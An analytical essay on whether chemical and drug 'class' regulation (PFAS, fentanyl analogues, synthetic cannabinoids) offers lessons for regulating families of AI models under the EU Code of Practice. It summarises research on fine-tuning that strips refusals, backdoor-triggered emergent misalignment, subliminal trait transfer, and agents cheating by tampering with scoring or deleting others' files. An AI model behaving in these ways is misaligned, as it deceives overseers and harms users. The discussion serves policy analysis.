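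Predicting a chemical's toxicity from similar chemicals can fail even when their structures differ only slightly. In the 1960s and 1970s, doctors in Japan and Italy found nerve damage in sandal and shoe makers who used glues containing n-hexane, a chain of six carbon atoms. Pentane, with five carbon atoms, and heptane, with seven, do little damage of this kind. The body turns hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which attacks proteins in nerve fibres. It cannot make this compound from pentane, and it makes very little of a similar one from heptane. A toxicologist who tested only pentane and heptane, and assumed a steady trend between them, would have wrongly concluded that hexane does little nerve damage too.

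Scientists explained the exception by tracing what the body does with hexane. For most of an AI model's abilities, nobody can yet give that kind of explanation.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a rule much like read-across. A provider may compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and skip some checks if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The rule applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify to skip checks on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons. The rule compares individual versions of models, so a provider can also use it for a new version of the same model.

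A model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 are exempt from both requirements. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know their own models well enough. In principle, GPT-4.1 could be a reference model, even though OpenAI released it without a system card.

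The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference, for example in architecture, behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

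The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A model that qualifies is exempt from most outside scrutiny. The provider doesn't need independent evaluators to test it before release. After release, the provider doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

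Even under lighter treatment, Samwald and colleagues still require the provider to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report explaining how the model meets the conditions for that treatment. A new model that clearly beats its predecessors on dangerous tasks can't qualify, so the rule is mainly useful for cheaper models and minor updates.

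The weakest part is the reliance on known differences. ECHA expects a company to explain why two chemicals should behave alike, whereas an AI provider can largely rely on not having found a reason why two models should behave differently. A provider that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators most likely to find them.

### How small steps add up

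The Code does not put a number on a "negligible" margin or a "minor" gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a variant may score two percentage points above its reference, and that each approved variant may become the reference for the next. If the original model scores s₀, the variant after n steps can score as much as:

sₙ = s₀ + 2n

If each variant can score up to two percentage points above the one before, a family of models that started at 40% on a test of hacking skill could reach 60% after ten variants. If the provider had to compare every variant with the original, the limit would stay at 42%.

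Random error doesn't push scores steadily upwards, but developers do, because they choose the variants that work better. Small gains are also hard to see. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, with both models succeeding about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05

That is five points, so a real rise of two points would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 5,000 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the evaluator compares the models task by task.

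It is unclear whether the Code allows a chain like this. The Code does not forbid a provider to use a model cleared by comparison as the next reference, but it requires a reference model to have completed the "full" assessment. A provider could argue that its variant did so, because the exemption from outside testing is part of the rules for that assessment. However, the Code elsewhere describes what a cleared model skipped as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model never completed it. The stricter reading seems better, since the Code also says it should be interpreted with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk, but adding a sentence to the Code would settle the matter.

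A provider whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another reference or carry out the checks it skipped. The Code does not specify what happens to models further along a chain.

American regulators have decades of experience with such chains in medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company can sell most moderate-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an earlier device, and the oldest predicates were already on sale when the law changed in May 1976.

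Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the predicates of the ASR XL artificial hip, meaning the earlier devices on which its clearance rested, and found 95 of them going back more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000, because too many patients needed a second operation. A committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) procedure could not reliably screen devices for safety, because many predicates had never been assessed for safety themselves.

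The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year by comparing each with an earlier one, and one faulty hip implant does not prove that most chains of such comparisons lead to unsafe devices. But AI developers could build a chain much faster than hip makers did. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, lists three Gemini 4 models with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026.

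Drug regulators largely avoid drift by fixing the reference. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States compares it with a reference product that the FDA designates, normally the original brand, rather than with another generic. The Code could similarly require every reference model to have had its own outside evaluation.

| Rule | What the new item is compared with | Can an item cleared by comparison be the next reference? |
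|---|---|---|
| Read-across under REACH | A substance with its own data | No, the prediction has to start from data |
| American generic drugs | A product the FDA designates | Normally no |
| American medical devices | A device legally on the market | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | A "safe reference model" | Unclear |

### What changes in a near copy

Compression usually leaves a model's abilities almost intact. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Storing the models' numbers in an 8-bit floating-point format caused essentially no loss of accuracy, and a well-tuned 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%. If the original can help with a cyberattack, the compressed version probably can too, which supports the third premise.

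Behaviour is less certain to stay the same after compression. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but badly after standard compression. This took a deliberate attack, so it is poor evidence about ordinary compression, but it means that testing the full model can't rule out a problem in the compressed one.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour cheaply, without an attack on the compression step. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on some ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less. Fine-tuning may also restore an ability the developer tried to leave out. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open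 biological models was effective, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect.

#### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that a small change can have broad effects is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

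A model trained on secure code gave no such answers, and a model trained on the same insecure code almost never did if the user in the training examples had asked for the code for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the answers, and the apparent intent behind it seems to have mattered.

In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An evaluator who didn't know about the marker would almost certainly have passed the model.

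The effect was weaker in some other models, and GPT-4o's rate was only about 6% on a broader set of questions chosen in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. The training data was also deliberately bad, unlike the data in most commercial fine-tuning. But the experiment is still a problem for the EU's rule, because the altered model had learned no new hacking skill and so could score no higher than GPT-4o on tests of dangerous ability. The provider would have to test its behaviour, or recognise the training data as an important difference.

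#### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that models can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

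The researchers got a similar result with misalignment, a more worrying trait. They made one copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A second copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from normal models.

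The transfer generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher a small step, Δθ_T. If the student then takes a small enough step, Δθ_S, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, then:

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The student usually moves partly towards the teacher's change, and doesn't move away from it. The proof covers only a single small step, but it helps explain why shared weights matter more than the content of the data.

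This partly supports the third premise. Descent from a common base gives regulators a reason to expect that some hazards will pass between models, even if the developer has filtered the training data. It is less useful for predicting hazards in models from different companies, or in new base models from the same company.

### What changes between releases

Successive releases are usually not near copies. A developer may change the model's size, its data and both stages of training, and outsiders rarely know how much stayed the same. Results from successive releases therefore don't directly test the third premise, but they show how reliably a shared brand or generation indicates similar test results.

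The largest jump so far is in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what the public can do with them.

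A regulator who relied on the test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra. The result for GPT-6 Astra was a good guide to whether GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed, but a poorer guide to how much money and time it would need. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower cost matters because more people can afford a cheaper attack.

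Even between the same two models, the size of the change depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that average success on realistic attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 15% to 30% at the medium level, and neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. GPT-6 Astra also refused more requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, 91.5% compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because hazard and safeguards both increased, no one could have told from the earlier model's results whether the overall risk had gone up or down.

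Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are probably more closely related. Epoch AI explains that an early internal version and a much stronger one from April 2026 shared the name, which led people to disagree about how good the model was. The earlier version solved one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete another. AISI later reported that the newer version solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But a rule that identified models by name would have treated the two versions as the same model.

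Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and an agent's cheating rate is the average share of runs in which it cheated. This rate varies widely among Google's models.

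| Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed runs that solved AISI's hardest network | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's attack scenarios | 27%, 59% |
| Mythos Preview, early and April versions | AISI's easier network | 3 of 10, 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan's cheating rate | 62.8%, 18.6%, 8.0% |
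| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's cheating rate | 1.1%, 0.8% |

Hydrogen and Neon belong to the same generation, and Gray Swan dates them six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The two GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released together, scored almost the same. A regulator therefore can't tell whether two models of the same generation will score alike without testing both.

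### Lighter checks and limits on whole families

Lighter checks on new versions of a tested model are easiest to defend for compressed versions and for abilities, where the original's results usually carry over. They are hard to defend for fine-tuned versions and for behaviour, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change how a model acts without improving its scores on dangerous tasks. A provider that wants to skip outside testing should at least have to repeat the tests of behaviour and safeguards on the new version.

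Class rules also have a problem if related models differ this much, because a hazard in one model is weak evidence about the others, and a limit on the whole family will restrict some models without the hazard. Toxicologists had the same problem with flame retardants and had to divide them into subclasses. The argument for restricting PFAS as a class is stronger because it rests mainly on persistence, which nearly all of them share, and less on toxicity, which varies.

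A dangerous ability in a base model is a fairly good reason to suspect the models made from it, since compression tends to preserve abilities and fine-tuning can bring back ones that seemed to be missing. A clean result for the base model is a weaker reason to trust them. The third premise is therefore most plausible for abilities that pass from a base model to its direct descendants, and much less plausible for behaviour across a brand. For example, a limit on every Gemini model because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most runs would also cover Gemini 4 Neon, which cheats in about one run in twelve.

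## How chemical and drug laws define a class

The fourth premise of the case for class rules is that lawmakers can find a better definition than a brand name, one that covers the variants without covering too much. Chemical and drug laws have defined classes by molecular structure, by a shared property, and by effects on people.

A structural definition names a piece of a molecule, and every substance that contains the piece belongs to the class. A chemist can classify a substance on paper before anyone has made it. But molecules with the same piece may not be equally harmful, and a maker can look for a different structure that serves the same purpose.

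A class defined by a property can include chemicals that have different structures but pose the same problem. REACH, for instance, treats a substance as very persistent if its half-life (the time it takes for half of it to break down) is more than 60 days in water or 180 days in soil or sediment. However, someone has to measure or estimate each substance's half-life, and a new substance stays outside the class until then.

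A definition by effect is based on what lawmakers want to prevent, so redesigning a drug doesn't help the seller if the new version still makes people high. But prosecutors have to prove the effect, and many familiar products also have that effect.

| Basis of the class | Example | What it catches unnecessarily | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A carbon atom bonded to two or three fluorine atoms | Members that do little harm | Different molecules that do the same harm |
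| Shared property | A half-life in water of over 60 days | Persistent substances with no other known hazard | Members nobody has measured, and toxic substances that break down quickly |
| Effect | Stimulating or depressing the central nervous system | Coffee, alcohol and many medicines, unless exempt | Substances whose effect nobody can prove |

### The EU's definition of PFAS

The EU's proposal to restrict all PFAS defines the class by chemical structure and justifies the restriction by the chemicals' persistence. Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted it in January 2023. The title page of the proposal, ECHA's *Annex XV Restriction Report* (2023), has "n.a." where a substance's identification numbers would go. In answers published by ECHA, the five countries explain that the chemical definition determines what is covered and that no complete list exists.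 Official lists range from 4,700 to more than 21,000 PFAS, which would make it very difficult to base a law on a list.

The OECD's definition covers any substance with at least one CF₃ or CF₂ group whose carbon atom has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached, according to National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026). Of the three refrigerants that followed one another under the Montreal Protocol, CFC-12 and HCFC-22 don't meet the definition, because their only carbon atom also carries chlorine. HFC-134a meets it, because one of its two carbon atoms is bonded only to three fluorine atoms and the other carbon. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) also meets it, though the proposal exempts the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides.

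A small change in a definition's wording can exclude a widespread chemical. The EPA's chemicals office has used a working definition of PFAS that requires two neighbouring carbon atoms with fluorine on both. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) has a CF₃ group but no fluorine on the neighbouring carbon, so this definition leaves it out, while the EU's includes it. TFA is the PFAS that environmental monitoring detects most often, according to *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Halleux, 2026). It also forms when certain pesticides and refrigerants break down.

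The restriction would ban making, selling or using PFAS after an 18-month transition period, with exemptions for named uses, most of them temporary. It would also ban products that contain more than 25 parts per billion of any one PFAS, 250 parts per billion of several combined, or 50 parts per million of PFAS in total. The last limit is especially useful for a class rule, because an inspector can screen a product by measuring its fluorine without knowing which PFAS are in it. The limit for single substances is harder to enforce. ECHA's risk committee noted that laboratories may not yet be able to detect some PFAS at that level, according to White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026).

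### The argument from persistence

According to Halleux, the five countries chose persistence because almost all PFAS either last a very long time or break down into other PFAS that do, while data on health effects exist for fewer than 50. A class that required proof of toxicity would therefore leave out most PFAS.

Persistence matters because of the way releases add up. Suppose a factory releases E tonnes of a chemical a year, and a fixed share of what is already in the environment breaks down each year at a rate k, which equals 0.69 divided by the half-life in years. The stock after t years is then:

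stock = (E ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

If a factory releases 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and the chemical's half-life is one year, the stock in the environment levels off at about 144 tonnes. If the factory then closes, less than 5 tonnes remain after five years. If the chemical doesn't break down at all, the stock grows by 100 tonnes a year, reaches 5,000 tonnes after 50 years, and stays at that level after the factory closes.

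The risk committee accepted this reasoning in the opinion it adopted on 2 March 2026. The committee treats PFAS as substances without a reliably safe level of exposure and uses emissions as a stand-in for risk. It also supported the OECD definition, and wanted to include a few subgroups that the five countries had left out. The countries believed that these subgroups break down completely, but the committee found too little evidence for this. Under its approach, a substance with the right structure is in the class unless someone shows that it breaks down completely.

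The weakness of this approach is that persistence alone doesn't make a chemical harmful. The committee answers that PFAS are extremely difficult and expensive to remove from water and soil, if they can be removed at all, so people would have to live with any harm that scientists discovered later. For example, scientists long thought TFA's toxicity was low, but in June 2026 the risk committee recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction.

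### Fluoropolymers and gases

Manufacturers object most strongly to including fluoropolymers, such as Teflon, in the PFAS class. Henry, Carlin and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for makers of these plastics, argued in *A Critical Review of the Application of Polymer of Low Concern and Regulatory Criteria to Fluoropolymers* that the molecules are too large to enter cells and don't dissolve in water. On this view, fluoropolymers have little in common with PFOA except some carbon-fluorine bonds. Canada left fluoropolymers out of its own PFAS class.

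The risk committee conceded much of this. It found only limited evidence that fluoropolymers move through the environment, build up in living things or poison them. It still included them because making them releases other PFAS, waste treatment can release more, and the plastics can wear down into tiny particles. Lohmann, Cousins and colleagues had made a similar case in 2020, and past pollution supports it. Both PFOA and GenX reached rivers from plants that used them to make fluoropolymers.

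However, this reply is mostly about the factories and the waste, which regulators could try to control directly. The five countries considered letting companies go on using PFAS under strict emission limits. The risk committee thought a full ban would work better, and said it lacked the information to set emission limits for PFAS factories. That is a reasonable argument for including fluoropolymers, but it is based on what regulators can manage rather than on a hazard that every member of the class shares.

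The committee also included fluorinated gases, although it recognised that they are generally not very toxic and that some of the newer ones warm the climate less than the older ones did. It included them because they are very persistent, travel far and make up a large part of all PFAS emissions. Both decisions follow from defining the class by structure and justifying it by persistence. If the justification had been toxicity, the committee would have found it hard to include either group.

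### From proposal to law

ECHA's other scientific committee, which weighs the social and economic costs of a restriction against its benefits, agreed a draft opinion on 10 March 2026. It accepted the grouping of PFAS and, like the risk committee, refused to exclude fluoropolymers. The risk committee preferred a ban with very few exceptions, but the economic committee found that exceptions for particular uses would better balance costs and benefits.

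A class this wide affects a great many companies. A consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments, and the five countries responded by adding eight sectors, including military equipment and printing, to the 14 they had first assessed in detail. The committees did not evaluate the new sectors one by one, because ECHA said this would take until well after 2026. *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) reports that the consultation on the economic committee's draft drew another 3,511 comments from 44 countries, more than 1,000 of them from Germany.

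The economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the five countries formally announced their plan (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*). The opinion supports new EU legislation, which is expected early in 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026). The European Commission must now draft the restriction. A committee of member states then votes on it, and approval requires 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. After that, the European Parliament and the Council usually have up to three months to object. The National Law Review doubts that enough governments still want a broad restriction, because the political mood has changed since 2023.

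Even if the PFAS restriction enters into force in the summer of 2027, the general ban will start only around the beginning of 2029. The procedure will then have taken longer than the five years needed, on average, to restrict a single PFAS. But companies make or use more than 1,400 of these chemicals, so one long procedure, if it succeeds, is still far quicker than hundreds of shorter ones.

According to the European Court of Auditors, nobody has started another EU procedure to restrict PFAS since the five countries made their proposal. The auditors don't say that the proposal caused this, but it would be an obvious explanation. Preparing a case against one PFAS takes years, and few governments would begin one while ECHA was already considering a proposal that covered the same chemical. If the member states reject the class restriction, the EU will also have lost several years in which it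 could have restricted individual PFAS.

Governments continued to restrict PFAS by other routes. They added a group of PFAS acids with long carbon chains to the Stockholm Convention in May 2025, and the EU has now put those with 9 to 21 carbon atoms on its list of persistent pollutants, as the French campaign group Générations Futures reported on 4 December 2026. The EU has also limited PFAS in food packaging since August 2026, and France banned them in cosmetics, clothing, shoes and ski wax from the start of 2026. The packaging rule and the French law cover PFAS as a class, but only in particular products, which is probably why governments could adopt them sooner.

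### Fourteen kinds of flame retardant

American scientists considered treating another group of chemicals, organohalogen flame retardants, as a single class and rejected the idea. Organohalogens are carbon-based molecules that contain a halogen, usually bromine or chlorine. In 2015 consumer, health and firefighters' groups asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban all flame retardants of this kind from children's products, furniture, mattresses and the casings of electronics. In 2017 the commission voted three to two to accept the petition, then asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how to assess the hazards of the class.

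The Academies' report, *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), listed 161 of these chemicals. Its committee concluded that they couldn't be treated as one class, because they had no common structure, physical property or predicted biological activity that set them apart. The committee sorted them into 14 subclasses, such as diphenyl ethers, organophosphates, and a group of phthalates, benzoates and imides. It advised regulators to draw each subclass as broadly as was scientifically justified. If the members with data showed similar effects, regulators could apply the result to the rest of the subclass. If the results conflicted, regulators would have to look for an explanation, and perhaps split the subclass.

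The committee warned that under the old method of testing chemicals one by one, regulators often treat a lack of data as a lack of hazard, which makes an untested substitute look safe. It disagreed with the petitioners about how far scientists could generalise about toxicity, which depends on much finer details of the molecule than persistence does.

Subclasses fit the evidence better, but they leave room for substitution. PentaBDE, the mixture that furniture makers used until 2004, consists of diphenyl ethers. TBB and TBPH, two of the main ingredients of its replacement, Firemaster 550, are a benzoate and a phthalate. Chlorinated tris, another replacement, is an organophosphate. A ban on the diphenyl ether subclass would have covered every PBDE, but manufacturers could still have switched to these replacements. Assessment is also slow. In 2024, seven years after the commission accepted the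 petition, its staff were still assessing the subclasses and it had not banned any of them in response.

### Fentanyl and the nitazenes

Illegal drug makers have a much stronger motive than chemical companies to look for substances just outside a regulated class, and they have no reputation with regulators to protect. Drug law is therefore close to a worst case for what happens after governments define a class.

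Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. By the mid-2010s, laboratories, many of them in China, were selling slightly altered versions that American law did not list. Prosecutors could use a 1986 law on "analogues", but they had to prove in each case that the new drug was substantially similar to a listed one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could also list new versions one at a time, but the makers would then alter the molecule again.

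In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned "fentanyl-related substances" as a group, and Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. The rule describes five places where a chemist can change the fentanyl molecule. For example, it covers any version in which a different acyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, plus whatever is attached to it) replaces the original. A substance with one or more of the five changes belongs to the class, whether or not anyone has made it. China, which had listed 25 fentanyl drugs individually, adopted a similar structural rule on 1 May 2019.

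The rules seem to have worked for the drugs inside the class. GAO reported in 2021 that American police laboratories had recorded about 7,000 encounters with previously unlisted relatives of fentanyl in 2016 and 2017, and about 800 in the next two years. China's rules took effect in the middle of the second period, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from each country's rules. American officials also said that direct shipments of fentanyl from China had almost stopped. Mexican groups instead made the drug from precursor chemicals, many of them Chinese, that the class did not cover.

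Deaths followed a different pattern. In the United States, deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to almost 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. The rise is weak evidence against the class rules, because fentanyl itself caused most of these deaths. It had been a controlled drug for decades, and a rule about its chemical relatives could do little to stop it. The later fall can't be credited to the rules either, because it began about five years after they took effect.

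Because the American class is defined by chemical structure rather than effect, it includes some drugs that may be harmless or useful along with deadly ones. When the Food and Drug Administration examined a few dozen drugs in the class, it found several with little or no opioid activity and at least one that seemed to block opioids, as the overdose remedy naloxone does.

Nitazenes are opioids that the Swiss company Ciba developed in the 1950s and never brought to market. They act on the same receptor as fentanyl, and some are stronger, but their core is a different ring structure, so a class defined as a list of changes to fentanyl could not cover them. All seven new opioids that countries reported to the EU's drugs agency in 2024 were nitazenes. The agency also reported that nitazenes were involved in 48% of drug deaths in Estonia and 28% in Latvia in 2023.

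It is unclear whether the class rules on fentanyl caused this shift. The agency has linked it to China's rule, but isotonitazene, the first nitazene to spread widely, was on sale in Europe by April 2019, a month before that rule took effect. Sellers may have been preparing for the rule, which China had promised in December 2018, or they may have found an old recipe. Estonia's fentanyl supply had already collapsed in 2017 after police raids, and the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium growing gave dealers elsewhere in Europe a reason to look for replacements for heroin.

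Governments responded by defining new classes. Britain adopted a structural definition of nitazenes in January 2025, and China followed that July. By then, toxicologists had begun to find another family of opioids, the orphines, which neither definition covers. Still, moving to a new family takes more work than slightly changing a known molecule, because sellers have to find a drug that works, learn to make it and persuade people to take it. The class rules seem to have made substitution harder and less frequent, though a seller who succeeds may be offering a drug that doctors and laboratories know even less about.

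### China's ban on synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids, sold under names such as "Spice", act on the same receptors as cannabis, often far more strongly. Most have a core, a linking piece, a head and a tail, and makers can swap each part separately. On 1 July 2021 China banned the drugs by describing seven general structures and listing the chemical groups that could occupy each position.

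New compounds outside the seven structures appeared within months. One family, the OXIZIDs, used a different link between the core and the rest of the molecule. Other makers added a bromine atom to the core or left off the tail. Deventer, Persson and colleagues (2023) tested some of these in *In vitro cannabinoid activity profiling of generic ban-evading brominated synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists and their analogs*. They found that brominated compounds with a tail could still activate the receptors strongly, while compounds without a tail were generally much weaker. Compounds without a tail may still be useful to dealers as ingredients, because a buyer can attach the tail in one further step.

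Countries reported 11 new synthetic cannabinoids to the EU's drugs agency in 2020, 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022 and 9 in 2023. Makers may have searched for gaps in China's ban and then started to run out of them, which would explain the rise and later fall. But the numbers had been changing for years before the ban, with 30 new compounds in 2014, and they depend on how hard each country looks. The design of the new molecules is better evidence that makers were avoiding the ban, since leaving off the tail makes little sense if the aim is a stronger drug.

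### Britain's definition by effect

Britain tried to end the search for drugs that existing laws didn't cover with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It bans making, selling and importing such substances for people to take, but generally not possessing them. Since the definition includes coffee and wine, the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Drugs that Britain already controlled stay under an older, stricter law.

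The definition soon led to disputes over what counts as an effect and which products are exempt. The government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", which people inhale for a brief rush, act on blood vessels and only indirectly on the brain, so ministers treated them as outside the Act. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the gas is also a medicine, but the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for parties were not exempt. For new drugs, prosecutors rely partly on laboratory tests of whether a substance activates particular receptors, which show a likely effect without anyone taking it. Each substance still has to be tested, which a structural definition avoids.

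The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and that open sale had largely ended. In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who said they had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2% in the year after the Act came in. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners, whom household surveys mostly miss.

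Deaths are the hardest result to interpret. In England and Wales, deaths involving these drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The Home Office had no comparison group and warned against attributing the changes to the Act. Within seven months of the Act taking effect, in December 2016, Britain had also moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids under its stricter drug law, which made possession a crime. The end of open sale can most safely be credited to the Act, because shopkeepers could no longer stay within the law by stocking a new molecule.

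## Which classes an AI rule could name

AI law can't define a class by structure, as the EU does for PFAS, because nobody can yet read a model's abilities from its weights. Lawmakers would have to define the class by something else, such as a dangerous ability, a forbidden output, a kind of development, or the company doing the development. Governments, companies or campaigners have tried or proposed each of these.

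Five cases test these definitions against the fourth premise:

1. **A distilled copy.** A small company trains a cheap model on a frontier model's answers.
2. **A small fine-tune.** Someone spends a few hundred dollars to remove a model's refusals.
3. **A weaker model with strong tools.** An operator gives a model from well behind the frontier specialist software and thousands of attempts.
4. **A foreign open-weight model.** A company abroad publishes a capable model's weights for anyone to download.
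5. **A narrow medical model.** A biotech company trains a model on protein sequences to design medicines.

A good class would include the first four, assuming each model still has the hazard the rule addresses. It would leave out the fifth, or the rule would give that model's maker only light duties.

### A dangerous ability in any model

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

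The pledge applies to whatever either company sells or runs in-house rather than to a named model, so a distilled or updated version should get the safeguards too. That makes it a small class rule, though it is voluntary and binds two companies. According to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied the same idea in legal form by defining "dual-use foundation models" partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards, because others can cheaply train these away, as Paul Scharre explained in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023). The definition also included models that someone could easily modify to have the dangerous ability.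 On paper, this handles small fine-tunes better than a compute threshold does.

But officials had no test ready for these abilities. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the commerce secretary to work out which technical conditions give a large model the potential to help with cyberattacks. Until then, the order used another compute threshold in place of ability, and a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a computing cluster of a certain size and speed.

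#### The ability that customers want

The main objection to banning an ability is that customers often pay for the same ability that makes a model dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

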